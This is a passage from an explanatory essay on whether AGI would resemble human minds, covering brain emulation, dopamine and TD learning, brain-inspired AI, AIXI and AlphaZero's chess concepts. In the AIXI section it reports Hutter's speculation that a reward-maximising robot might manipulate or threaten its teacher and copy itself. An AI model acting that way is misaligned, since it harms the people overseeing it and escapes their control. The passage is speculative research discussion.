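Eth doubts that this is possible. A neuron processes information inside its cell body, its axon (the fibre that carries its output) and its dendrites (the branches that receive signals), so it is more complex than a simple switch. Neurons use about 10 common neurotransmitters and some 200 neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how cells respond. Some of these bypass synapses by drifting through the fluid between cells. Neurons also influence their neighbours through electric fields, and glia, the brain's other main type of cell, can affect the signals between neurons.

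Eth argues that no existing method can measure all this. An electron microscope shows structure but not activity, because the brain has to be dead. MRI scanners work on living brains but can't resolve anything as small as a synapse, and electrodes inside cells record only a few cells at a time. Experiments on cells in a dish may mislead, since cells can behave differently in a living brain. Eth therefore expects emulation to need large numbers of nanoscale probes inside living synapses, which no one has built.

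Sandberg and Bostrom considered nearly all of these complications in their 2008 roadmap. They discuss glia, drifting chemicals and electric fields, and mostly find that a large computer could simulate them. Glia, for example, might increase the memory needed tenfold, but they change over seconds rather than milliseconds, so they would add much less to the processing. Sandberg and Bostrom also answer the objection that a dead brain shows no activity. People have recovered from near-drowning in cold water after their brain activity temporarily stopped, and they were still themselves. A scan would probably lose the last memories before death, but the structure of the brain seems to preserve the rest.

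The real disagreement is over what researchers must measure in the particular brain they want to copy. The roadmap's plan is to combine mass scanning with separate experiments on living cells. Scientists would study samples of each type of neuron and synapse, build models of how they behave, use the models to plan better experiments, and repeat this until the models were good enough. They would then apply the models to everything in the scan. In symbols, if $s$ is all that a scan shows about a synapse and $b$ is how the synapse behaves, the plan needs a rule $h$ such that

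$$b = h(s).$$

Eth's list shows that the rule must be complicated, but such a rule could still exist. The plan would fail if two synapses could look identical in a scan but behave differently in ways that matter. This is a serious worry for today's connectomes, because electron microscopes miss many of the molecules that determine a synapse's strength.

The fly model is evidence for the roadmap's view. Shiu and colleagues left out almost everything on Eth's list and gave every neuron the same simple behaviour, yet their model predicted most of the responses they tested. Lappalainen and colleagues had a similar result with a model of about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system. They took the connections from partial wiring data. They didn't know how strong the synapses were, so they set the strengths by training the model to detect movement in film clips. Several types of model neuron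 then came to respond as their real counterparts do, for example by preferring movement in one direction. The model did much worse when the researchers changed the wiring or mixed up excitation and inhibition.

Evidence from the worm supports Eth's view. Randi and colleagues (2023) measured the signals between 23,433 pairs of neurons by stimulating single neurons and recording the responses of others. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because many travelled outside the synapses. The worm may be an extreme case, since it relies unusually heavily on such signals and many of its neurons don't fire in spikes. But the results show that good predictions about feeding in a fly don't guarantee good predictions for every behaviour in every animal.

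Wiring seems to determine much about which neurons can affect each other, but less about how strongly or when. Pospisil and colleagues propose using the wiring to guide experiments. A fly has about 20 billion pairs of neurons, far too many to test, but only about one pair in 10,000 is connected by synapses. If the other pairs have no important direct effects on each other, researchers need to measure only about two million pairs. The worm results suggest that this assumption will sometimes fail.

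Eth is probably right that a bare wiring map will not be enough, but the case for nanoscale probes is weaker, because it depends on scans of dead tissue showing only structure, and newer methods can also show some of the chemistry. In expansion microscopy, technicians make preserved tissue swell until fine detail is visible under an ordinary light microscope, and attach coloured labels to particular proteins. Kang and colleagues (2024) mapped more than 20 proteins in one piece of mouse brain. Such labels could distinguish synapses that look the same under an electron microscope, although nobody has used them on a whole mammalian brain at the necessary resolution.

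Zanichelli and colleagues recommend learning to infer function from structure in worms, young zebrafish and flies, where researchers can measure both, and then applying the method to mammals. Their plan is close to the roadmap's, and they acknowledge that the inference problem is still unsolved. Researchers have recorded about 70,000 neurons in a single zebrafish for two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light, and they have been preparing a connectome of the same fish. If a model based on the connectome can predict the recordings, scanning after death will look much more promising.

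### How closely the models resemble the animals

Existing models resemble the animals they are based on only in part. The fly model has a real fly's connections, but it uses one kind of simple unit in place of many kinds of neuron. It has no body, so it reproduces only the activity of neurons that would produce feeding or grooming, not the behaviour itself. BAAIWorm has a body and more realistic neurons, but it reproduces only one way of moving.

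None of these models reproduces a particular individual, as an upload would. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that someone who knew an animal should be able to recognise it in its emulation, and that researchers could train an animal before scanning it and check whether the emulation remembers the training. Flies would suit both tests because they can learn, and even genetically identical flies have lasting individual habits, such as a tendency to turn left or right. No one has yet shown that an emulated fly turns the same way as the fly it came from.

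Emulations are even further from reproducing motives. Hungry flies prefer cooler places than well-fed flies do, and flies kept alone become more aggressive. These changes depend heavily on hormones and neuromodulators, which most current models leave out. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that an emulation will need to include all such chemicals, because they affect perception, mood and learning. If builders copied a person's wiring correctly but got the chemistry wrong, the emulation might keep many of that person's memories and skills but have quite different moods and desires.

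## The record of routes based on neuroscience

Designers who take the neuroscience-based route need a principle from the brain, but they don't need the details of any individual brain's wiring or chemistry. The best-documented case is a method of learning to predict rewards. Ideas moved in both directions between computer science and neuroscience, because computer scientists had the method before anyone found signs of it in the brain.

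### Reward prediction in monkeys and machines

A chess player who loses on move 40 may have made the fatal mistake on move 15. Any learner whose rewards come late has this problem, and waiting for the outcome means remembering every step that might have led to it. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced to psychology and biology in the early 1980s, corrects predictions along the way. The learner keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of the total future reward it can expect from each situation $s$. After every step it calculates an error,

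$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

where $r$ is the reward it has just received, $s'$ is the new situation, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a monkey sees a light that often comes before a drop of juice. It values the light at 0.6, the juice is worth 1, nothing else will follow, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. When the juice arrives, the error is

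$$\delta = 1 + 0.9 \times 0 - 0.6 = 0.4.$$

The outcome is better than predicted, so the learner raises its estimate. If it corrects half of each error, the estimate rises to 0.8 and the next drop of juice produces an error of 0.2. The errors keep shrinking until the learner fully predicts the juice from the light.

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared this error with recordings from single neurons in monkeys' brains. These neurons release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation, and were recorded while the monkeys learned to touch a lever for juice when a light came on. The table compares the neurons' firing with the TD error, assuming for simplicity that the juice follows one step after the light and that a trained monkey values the light at 1.

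| Event | TD error | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives before training | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1 | Burst of firing |
| The light comes on after training | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | Burst of firing |
| The expected juice arrives | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0 | No change |
| The expected juice fails to arrive | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | Firing falls below its usual rate |

A neuron that simply responded to juice would fire in the third case and show no change in the fourth. The fall in firing is the most striking match, because it comes when the juice was due but nothing happens.

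The same error explains why a rat that already knows a light predicts food learns nothing about a sound that comes on with the light. The rat already expects the food, so there is no error to learn from.

The match is imperfect, since between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons responded in this way, and unpleasant events such as puffs of air did not produce the same bursts. To get the timing right, Schultz and colleagues also had to assume a separate brain signal for each moment after the light, and they admitted that almost nothing was known about how brains keep track of such intervals. Journals were slow to accept the idea. Read Montague told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that the first paper on the monkey data, Montague et al. (1996), was rejected seven times.

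Because the algorithm came before its match with the recordings, the case gives some support to convergence. But the two were not fully independent. Schultz and colleagues note that data on how animals learn to predict events originally inspired TD learning, and an algorithm meant to capture animals' behaviour has a better chance than most of matching their brains. Still, many mechanisms could produce the same behaviour, and nothing in that behaviour required a group of neurons to broadcast the error. The equation also has a justification that doesn't depend on animals. Any correct forecast of long-run reward has to satisfy

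$$V(s) = E[r + \gamma V(s')],$$

where $E$ means the average over what might happen next, and the TD error measures how far a forecast is from doing so. Engineers who needed good forecasts had reason to use it whether or not monkeys did.

The equation does not specify what counts as the reward $r$, which is largely determined by evolution in animals and by designers in machines. A program that earns points in a video game can therefore learn by the same rule as a thirsty monkey without sharing any of the monkey's desires. In 2013 DeepMind built a program that learned to play Atari games, which Asterisk describes as partly a digital echo of dopamine-based learning. The program's learning also resembled the way the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, replays past experience.

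### How much today's systems owe to neuroscience

Hassabis and three co-authors made the historical case for neuroscience in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), tracing both deep learning and reinforcement learning to research on brains and animal behaviour. Anthony Zador and colleagues made a similar case in a 2023 paper calling for more research that combines neuroscience and AI. In a survey of brain-inspired computing, Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) trace this influence back to the simplified neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in the 1940s. They also credit David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the visual system with inspiring convolutional networks, which were for years the standard way to recognise images.

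More recently, the brain inspired attention, the central operation of the transformer. According to Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was impressed in the early 2010s by the brain's ability to concentrate on one thing and block out the rest, and his team built a similar filter into neural networks. For instance, a network has to connect "she" with Maria in the sentence "Anna thanked Maria because she had helped".

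Bengio and others made the filter soft so that training could adjust it. The filter might give Maria a weight of 80% and Anna 20%. Training traces errors back through the network's calculations, which is possible because these weights vary smoothly. It couldn't trace errors through a filter that abruptly kept one name and dropped the other.

Language models owe somewhat more to the study of minds than the engineering history of attention suggests. But Bengio borrowed the idea of a general ability rather than a brain mechanism, and the mathematics of training shaped the version that worked, so it is still reasonable to class the transformer as de novo.

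Sutton took the opposite view of AI's history in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers had repeatedly tried to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, and that general methods that could use more computing power had repeatedly overtaken those programs. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Asterisk reports that by about 2020 many AI researchers had accepted this lesson and also applied it to details taken from the brain. Transformers kept improving with more data and computing power, and neuroscience was too primitive to offer a clear alternative.

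The lesson counts more against some borrowed ideas than others. A programmer who copies the layout of the visual system by hand may be building in a detail that a large network would learn anyway, or do better without. TD learning, by contrast, is a simple, general method that improves with experience, and Sutton himself helped to invent it after studying how animals learn. Much of the dispute goes away if neuroscience and psychology supplied a few general ideas early on, and most of the later gains came from engineering and scale. Such ideas put few limits on what the finished system will be like. For example, knowing that a network learns by changing its connections doesn't help predict whether it will get bored.

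Newer arguments for neuroscience are mostly about what today's systems still lack. Asterisk's essay concedes that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules, but argues that they have more to learn from the brain about training signals, the rewards and errors that a system learns from. Many researchers, however, think large enough language models will need neither continual learning nor an explicit model of the world. If they are right, the brain's solutions to those problems may have little influence on the first AGI.

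### Programmes that start from the brain

The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese organisation, has promoted an unusually literal version of neuroscience-based design since 2015. Yamakawa (2021) argues in *The whole brain architecture approach* that there are too many ways to combine learning methods for builders to try them all. They can instead limit themselves to combinations arranged like the brain, which is already generally intelligent. They would make a machine-learning module for each part of the brain and connect the modules as the brain's parts are connected.

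Few programmers know enough neuroscience to design software modelled on the brain, so the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative divides the work. Some people prepare a "brain reference architecture", and others write software from it. The reference combines a wiring diagram of the brain with a diagram of software components that could do a region's job while passing signals along the same routes. The smallest units in the wiring diagram are groups of similar neurons in the same region, so it is far coarser than a connectome. For example, in the basal ganglia, which help to select actions, one group of neurons corresponds to a component that calculates the value of each action, and the dopamine neurons correspond to a component that sends out the temporal-difference (TD) error.

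Yamakawa calls the component diagrams hypothetical because the wiring alone doesn't determine what a region computes. Several diagrams can fit the same circuit, so two programs might both match the anatomy but work quite differently. Software also tends to become less like the brain as developers improve it. Yamakawa therefore wants separate checks on whether the reference fits the neuroscience and whether the software fits the reference.

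The Initiative's researchers have so far produced only parts of a brain-like system. Taniguchi, Fujii and colleagues (2025), in *Brain Reference Architecture Integration of Hippocampal Formation and Amygdala*, worked on joining the diagrams for the hippocampal formation, which handles places and memories, and the amygdala, which learns fears. They aim to build a system whose emotions influence how it finds its way. Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on the Brain-Morphic Software Implementation and Testing System (BITS)*, acknowledge that the approach "struggles with building large-scale brain-inspired systems", and they propose a framework to help developers design and test such systems.

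The Thousand Brains Project copies one small part of the brain many times. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes it as a platform for AI and robotics that uses the brain's principles. It relies on the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's proposal that the neocortex consists largely of copies of one basic unit, the cortical column. Jeff Hawkins, whose earlier work led to HTM, adds that each column learns models of whole objects by tracking which part of an object its small patch of eye or skin is sensing.

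Monty, the project's first system, has "learning modules" in place of columns. As a sensor moves over a mug, a module records what the surface is like at each point, using coordinates fixed to the mug. To recognise an object later, the module starts with many guesses about what the object is, which way it is turned and where the sensor is on it. After each movement, the module raises or lowers each guess's score according to whether it predicted the new sensation. If the only remaining candidates are a mug and a soup can, the module can send the sensor to where the mug's handle should be. Several modules can also compare their guesses to reach an answer in fewer steps.

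Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, trained Monty on 77 simulated household objects, each in 14 orientations. Monty then identified 98.6% of them in those orientations and 93% in new, random ones. With sensor noise, new orientations and every surface turned the same bright blue, it still identified 73.1%. Like people, Monty could also learn the objects one after another and forget little, while a vision transformer forgot earlier objects as it learned new ones.

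People recognise objects mainly by shape, whereas many image networks rely heavily on texture, so Monty's success with blue objects also resembles human behaviour. That success is partly due to a rule in the program that lets a mismatch in the angle or curve of a surface lower a guess's score, but not a mismatch in colour. Leadholm and colleagues based this rule on human behaviour, so the blue test doesn't show that a preference for shape arises from cortical columns alone.

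Training Monty took about 528 million times less computation than training the transformer that matched its accuracy. This comparison somewhat favours Monty, because the transformer had first been trained on 14 million images in more than 21,000 categories, not just on the 77 objects. Monty resembles the brain mainly in its organisation, since its modules store lists of points instead of imitating neurons. The 2025 tests did not include objects that move or change.

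Start-ups have also taken up the idea. In October 2025, Semafor's *New AI research claims to be getting closer to modeling human brain* reported on one of them, Pathway, whose developers say their variant of the transformer works more like a brain. According to the company's paper, *The Dragon Hatchling*, only a small share of the network's units are active at any time, and connections strengthen between units that are active together. The network performed about as well as GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at the same size. Because it learned from human text, any human-like behaviour might come from that text rather than from its brain-like parts.

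Some designs take little from the brain beyond its division into regions. *Brain-inspired AI Agent* (Yu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) assigns an image-recognition network to the primary visual cortex and a language model to part of the prefrontal cortex, which handles planning and other complex thought. This assignment doesn't make the language model work like the prefrontal cortex.

An older program is better evidence that an AI design copied from the human mind can reproduce human failings. In the 1980s the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed a theory of consciousness in which specialised parts of the mind compete to put information into a small "global workspace", where all the other parts can use it. The computer scientist Stanley Franklin built a program based on this theory. Scientific American reports that the program missed information when its attention shifted, which made it as bad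 at multitasking as people are. The workspace's small size probably caused these errors, so other programs designed with the same limit may make them too.

Global workspace theory, like TD learning, moved in both directions between AI and neuroscience. Baars drew on AI programs whose modules competed for attention or shared a common "blackboard". Much later, a team at the Tokyo company Araya studied Perceiver, a DeepMind network that combines text, images and sound, and found the hallmarks of a global workspace, although its designers had not set out to build one. This is modest evidence that AI design and the brain converge on similar architectures.

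Neuromorphic chips are a separate matter. Shankar and colleagues describe hardware that computes with brief spikes, as neurons do, and keeps memory close to processing, mainly to save energy. Engineers have also developed spiking versions of the transformer. Running a language model on such a chip might use less electricity, but it would not give the model a person's memories or fears. An emulation of a human brain could in principle have both while running on ordinary chips.

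### A human way of learning with different motives

Byrnes considers what would follow if a neuroscience-based programme succeeded. *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!* describes an AGI that uses "similar principles of learning and cognition as the human brain". He divides the brain into two subsystems. He estimates that the learning part, which includes the cortex and cerebellum, accounts for more than 90% of the brain's volume. The steering part, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies the drives. Squirrels and people may have broadly similar learning parts, but their steering parts reward different things, such as burying nuts for squirrels and gaining status for people.

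A 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, cited in Asterisk, provides indirect evidence for this division. It found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Byrnes's theory would predict this because a general learner can consist of the same few parts repeated many times, while a large collection of specific drives probably needs many specialised parts.

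The theory also has to explain how a fixed drive can respond to something learned. Someone may feel ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist they admire, even though the brainstem has no concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that the learning part contains "Thought Assessors", circuits that learn to predict what the steering part is about to do. A baby laughs at tickling, perhaps because it detects a slight threat in a safe situation. A Thought Assessor that learns which thoughts come before laughter could later link the same reaction to a joke.

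Songbirds show that learned information can affect rewards. A young bird remembers an older bird's song and practises it, and its dopamine neurons respond to how close each note comes to the remembered one. When it sings to a potential mate, its brain suppresses these error signals. These findings support the general idea but not the particular circuits that Byrnes proposes, and Asterisk acknowledges that the details of the theory are far from confirmed.

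Engineers who copied only the learning part would have to choose the drives themselves. Byrnes thinks an AGI would probably need curiosity, at least early in its training, and perhaps a tendency to pay attention to people and language. He doesn't think it would need hunger, disgust, guilt or sympathy. Engineers could instead give it a desire to increase a company's bank balance by changing the reward $r$ in the TD equation and keeping the learning rule the same. The resulting machine might be able to explain guilt without having any motivation to avoid it.

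Byrnes's main evidence that intelligence doesn't depend on ordinary social instincts is that some people with little sympathy or remorse can still master science and carry out elaborate plans. But these people still feel hunger and pain, they grew up among other people, and Byrnes accepts that they have some social instincts. Their example makes it plausible that an AGI could do without guilt, but it is weaker evidence that a mind could develop with hardly any human drives.

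Hawkins agrees that the neocortex has no goals of its own and sees this as a reason not to fear machines modelled on it. Byrnes replies that no one plans to build a cortex by itself, because a machine that gets things done also needs a steering part. To give a machine human compassion, its builders would have to find out how the brain's steering part produces it. Neuroscientists have identified cells in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and company attractive, but Byrnes regards writing a similar drive for a machine as an unsolved problem.

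## Systems built from first principles or trained without human examples

Neuroscience-based designs start from the brain, and language models start from human writing. A few systems use neither. If one of them still has human concepts or habits, it can't have copied them, so convergence is the most likely explanation. The two most instructive cases are AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000 and that exists only as mathematics, and DeepMind's AlphaZero, a working system that can only play board games.

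### AIXI

AIXI combines decision theory with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction. Decision theory identifies the best action for an agent that knows how likely each outcome is, and Solomonoff's theory supplies those probabilities when they are unknown. Hutter (2003) argues in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible".

The agent and its environment take turns. In cycle $k$ the agent takes an action $a_k$, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. This goes on until a final cycle, $m$. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the agent's choice in one line:

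$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- Each $q$ is a program that might be the environment. $U$ is a general-purpose computer that runs $q$ on the agent's actions and prints observations and rewards. The last sum includes only programs whose output matches everything the agent has seen so far, plus the possible future under consideration.
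- The weight of a program is $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. Every extra bit halves the weight, so simple explanations count for more.
- The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end.
- The alternating maxima and sums look ahead. At each future turn the agent takes the action with the best result, averaged over everything the environment might do in reply.
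- "Arg max" picks out the action that comes out best.

Suppose the agent has one cycle left and a choice of two buttons. It has only ever pressed the left one, which has paid 1 point each time. Infinitely many programs would fit this history, but imagine there are only two. In program A, which is 10 bits long, the left button always pays 1 and the right button pays nothing. Program B is 13 bits long and differs only in the final cycle, when the left button pays nothing and the right one pays 5. The weights are $2^{-10}$ and $2^{-13}$, a ratio of 8 to 1, so A has a probability of 8/9 and B has 1/9. The expected rewards are

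$$\text{left: } \tfrac{8}{9}\times 1 \approx 0.89, \qquad \text{right: } \tfrac{1}{9}\times 5 \approx 0.56.$$

AIXI presses the left button. If the right button gave 10 points under program B, its expected value would be 1.11 points, and AIXI would press it instead. A complicated explanation keeps some influence on AIXI's choices until an observation contradicts it.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so "unbiased" is a slight exaggeration. A language with short commands for one kind of world makes that kind of world look simpler.

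No computer can run AIXI, partly because it would have to search through infinitely many possible environments, as *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) explains. Another reason is that some programs run forever without printing their next output, and no general method can identify all of them. Hutter calls AIXI limit-computable, meaning that a computer could keep revising its guess about the best action and would eventually settle on the right one, but could never be sure that it had.

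One simpler version, AIXItl, limits how long the programs may be and how long they may run, but it is still hopelessly slow. There are about $10^{301}$ programs of 1,000 bits, which is the length of about 125 characters of ordinary text. The most successful approximation that Hutter describes, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the set of all programs with a family of simple predictors based on recent events, and it samples possible futures instead of examining them all. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues reported that the same program had learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a very small version of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules.

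Hutter hoped that a variant of an AIXI approximation would learn hundreds of arcade games from the 1980s. DeepMind's Atari program began to do this in 2013, but it used a neural network and temporal-difference learning instead.

### How little of human psychology AIXI contains

AIXI remembers everything that has happened to it. It starts with practically no knowledge and has no built-in language, emotions or logic. Hutter suggests that it would learn to reason logically if doing so earned more reward, though no one has proved this.

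AIXI also lacks the limits that might make a machine think like a person. It has unlimited computing power, so it doesn't need shortcuts such as Wentworth's short summary of a gas, although short programs may happen to contain them. Cannell's argument that shared limits lead to shared algorithms therefore doesn't apply to AIXI, but it could apply to any approximation that someone builds, because that machine would have limited computing power.

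AIXI acts only to maximise reward. Hutter imagines putting it in control of a humanoid robot and rewarding it for a charged battery, undamaged parts and a teacher's approval. He expects the robot to learn from the teacher, but lists manipulating or threatening the teacher as other ways to get more reward. He thinks it would probably copy itself if that served its goals, and might even destroy itself if its upbringing had led it to expect unlimited reward afterwards. He leaves open whether it would be curious without an extra reward for curiosity. These are guesses about what he calls "essentially unexplored terrain", but none depends on the robot feeling affection, shame or boredom.

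Hutter and Shane Legg also used AIXI to define intelligence. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, they measure an agent's intelligence by the total reward it can expect across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. The measure is also uncomputable. It makes no reference to people, and the human world is one of the infinitely many environments it covers.

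So general intelligence can be defined without reference to human psychology. This supports Sotala's claim that AGI *may* have little resemblance to the human psyche. It is much weaker evidence about what AGI will be like, because every real machine will have limits that AIXI lacks, and many will have learned from people.

### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) from the rules alone, with a separately trained network for each game. The network takes in a position $s$ and produces two outputs:

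$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s).$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$ is a set of probabilities for the next move, $v$ is the predicted result of the game, and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable connection strengths. The strengths start at random values, so the program's early moves make no sense.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, describe how it improves in a cycle:

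1. The program plays games against itself. Before each move it runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue, using a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The search concentrates on moves that the network rates highly and uses $v$ to judge where they lead. The share of simulations that each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. These are usually better than $\mathbf{p}$ because they involve looking ahead.
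2. The program stores the most recent million positions, together with their search results and the final result of each game.
3. Training adjusts the network so that $\mathbf{p}$ moves closer to $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and $v$ moves closer to the actual result, $z$.
4. After every 1,000 training steps, the improved network takes over the self-play. Better games then provide better training data.

The quantity that training reduces, known as the loss, is

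$$L = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the error in predicting the result. The second is large when the network gives a low probability to moves that the search prefers. The third, scaled by a small constant $c$, penalizes very large connection strengths.

Suppose the search runs 600 of its 800 simulations on one move and 200 on another, so that $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is 0.75 and 0.25. If the network gives each move a probability of 0.5, the second term is about 0.69. Changing those probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3 lowers the term to about 0.57. Suppose also that the network gives $v = 0.2$ for a player who goes on to win, which counts as 1. The first term is then $0.8^2 = 0.64$, and raising $v$ to 0.5 would reduce it to 0.25.

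AlphaZero learned without examples of human play, and its training loss does not reward playing like a person. But it still depended on human input. DeepMind's engineers gave it the rules, the search method and a network whose layers have the same layout as the board, and people had invented the games.

AlphaZero is also a narrow system. A network trained on chess can't play Go. It can show whether a system trained without human examples arrives at the ideas people have developed about the same game, but not whether a general mind would have human concepts of justice or friendship.

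### Human concepts without human games

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's neural network. They took many of the concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program with hand-written formulas for features such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They also wrote 116 of their own, such as whether a pawn is pinned to the king.

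For each concept they trained a "probe", a simple formula that tries to calculate the concept from the activity in one layer of the network. If $h$ is that activity, the probe for a numerical concept is

$$g(h) = w \cdot h + b,$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. They used up to 100,000 positions from human games to train each probe, and tested it on others. A score of 1 means that the probe recovers the concept perfectly, and a score of 0 means that it does no better than always guessing the average. The probe has to be simple, because a complicated one might work out the concept by itself. As a further check, McGrath and colleagues tried the same method on the bare board and on an untrained network.

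Many concepts were hard to recover from the network until about 32,000 of the million training steps, and then the scores rose quickly. By 64,000 steps, McGrath and colleagues could recover Stockfish's overall assessment of a position from the tenth of the network's 20 main layers with a score above 0.75. The network had also learned to recognize when the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move.

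The most striking match is in the value of the pieces. Beginners learn that a queen is worth about nine pawns and a knight or bishop about three. McGrath and colleagues estimated AlphaZero's own values by predicting its forecast $v$ from the difference in the number of each kind of piece:

$$\hat{v} = \tanh(w_1 d_{\text{pawn}} + w_2 d_{\text{knight}} + w_3 d_{\text{bishop}} + w_4 d_{\text{rook}} + w_5 d_{\text{queen}} + b).$$

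The tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and 1, and each weight $w$ shows how much a piece matters. After about 128,000 steps, the weights came close to the conventional values.

Before he had seen the other results, Kramnik compared games between versions from different stages of training. He found that the version at 16,000 steps misjudged the value of pieces, while the version at 32,000 steps understood it well and won all 100 games against the earlier one. The version at 64,000 steps was better at judging when a king was in danger. This order, with piece values first and subtler ideas later, fits what the probes found and resembles how children tend to learn chess.

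This is good evidence for convergence, at least in chess. The queen can reach more squares than any other piece, so any strong player, human or machine, has a reason to value it. Wentworth's hypothesis predicts this kind of overlap between minds that deal with the same world.

### Where AlphaZero's chess differs

The overlap was only partial. As AlphaZero grew stronger, Stockfish's formula for threats became harder to recover from AlphaZero's network. The number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop was never easy to recover.

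AlphaZero's openings also developed differently from those of human players. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of first moves by their entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of each move. White has 20 possible first moves, so a player who chose among them at random would have an entropy of $\log_2 20 \approx 4.32$ bits. AlphaZero began there and narrowed its choices to an average of 2.86 bits. Recorded human games went the other way, from 0.33 bits between 1400 and 1800, when nearly everyone advanced the king's pawn, to 1.87 bits in top-level play at the end of the twentieth century. The comparison is not quite fair, since the human records come mostly from experts, while AlphaZero's history includes its time as a beginner.

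Separate training runs of AlphaZero could also produce networks that favored different moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, Black has two main replies that many experts now consider equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained the program four times from different random starting points. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the second reply between 86% and 89%. The builders, rules and method were the same each time, so the route used to build a system does not fully determine even how it plays chess.

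A probe can show that a network contains information about a concept, but not that the network uses it to choose a move. The probe may also pick up something that merely tends to accompany the concept. Because McGrath and colleagues began with a list of human concepts, their probes could find only human concepts. They tried another method that didn't need such a list, but most of the patterns it found in the later layers remained unexplained.

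### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that those probes would miss. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, chose different moves. They then compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search selected with worse lines it had explored.

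They represented a concept as a direction in the network's activity, written as a list of numbers $v_c$. If $h_t^+$ is the activity after $t$ moves of the preferred line and $h_t^-$ is the activity at the same point in a worse line, they looked for the solution to

$$\min \lVert v_c \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v_c \cdot h_t^+ \ge v_c \cdot h_t^- \ \text{ for every } t.$$

The concept has to be at least as strong throughout the preferred line as in the worse one. The inequality was reversed for plans that work by avoiding something. Minimizing the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v_c$ keeps the concept simple.

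Most of the resulting directions were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. First, to check whether a concept could be taught, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. Then, to test for novelty, they rebuilt each remaining concept from patterns of network activity and kept it only if patterns from AlphaZero's games did this better than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remainder, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

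The novelty test depends on AlphaZero's network, which learned from AlphaZero's games and may therefore represent the ideas in them in more detail than ideas that only people use. An idea could also be well known to grandmasters but too rare in their games to show up.

Four of the world's best players then tried to learn the surviving concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, identifies the players as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first solved a set of puzzles, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

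| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into chasing it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would lose without that weakness. Strong players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but this combination surprised the grandmaster.

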